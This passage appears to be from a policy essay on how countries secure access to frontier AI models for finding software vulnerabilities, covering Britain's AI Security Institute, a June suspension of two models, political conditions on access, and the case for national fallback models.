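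Britain's experience suggests that technical expertise helps a country get access. AISI could test Mythos Preview when most of Europe could not. Its £100 million in public funding is less than a twentieth of what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier project. But AISI did not protect British users from the June order. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5.

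Access also depends on political relationships. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Washington had objected to partners it considered too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A government may therefore lose access because of a company's business ties, even if the government's own security is good. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a group could afford a stronger shared model and might bargain better, but its members would have to agree on who controls the model.

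Countries without access still benefit when others repair software they share. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, for example, users everywhere can install the update. Countries are less likely to get such help with software that only they use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the tax system of a country with six million inhabitants would affect far fewer, and foreign companies are unlikely to search that system for flaws unasked.

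A national model could be most useful for code that is too sensitive to share with a foreign company, even if the model is months behind the leading US systems. Anthropic normally requires members of its access programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. A defence ministry may refuse to send its code abroad on those terms, and searching that code for vulnerabilities with a weaker model on its own machines is better than not searching it at all. The ministry could still use negotiated access for less sensitive code.

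A fallback also has to be in place before a cut-off. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published after the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that called the two models, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically. It warned that a replacement may need its own checks on data handling and reliability. A government that has never run its security tools on the national model would have to do all of this during an emergency.
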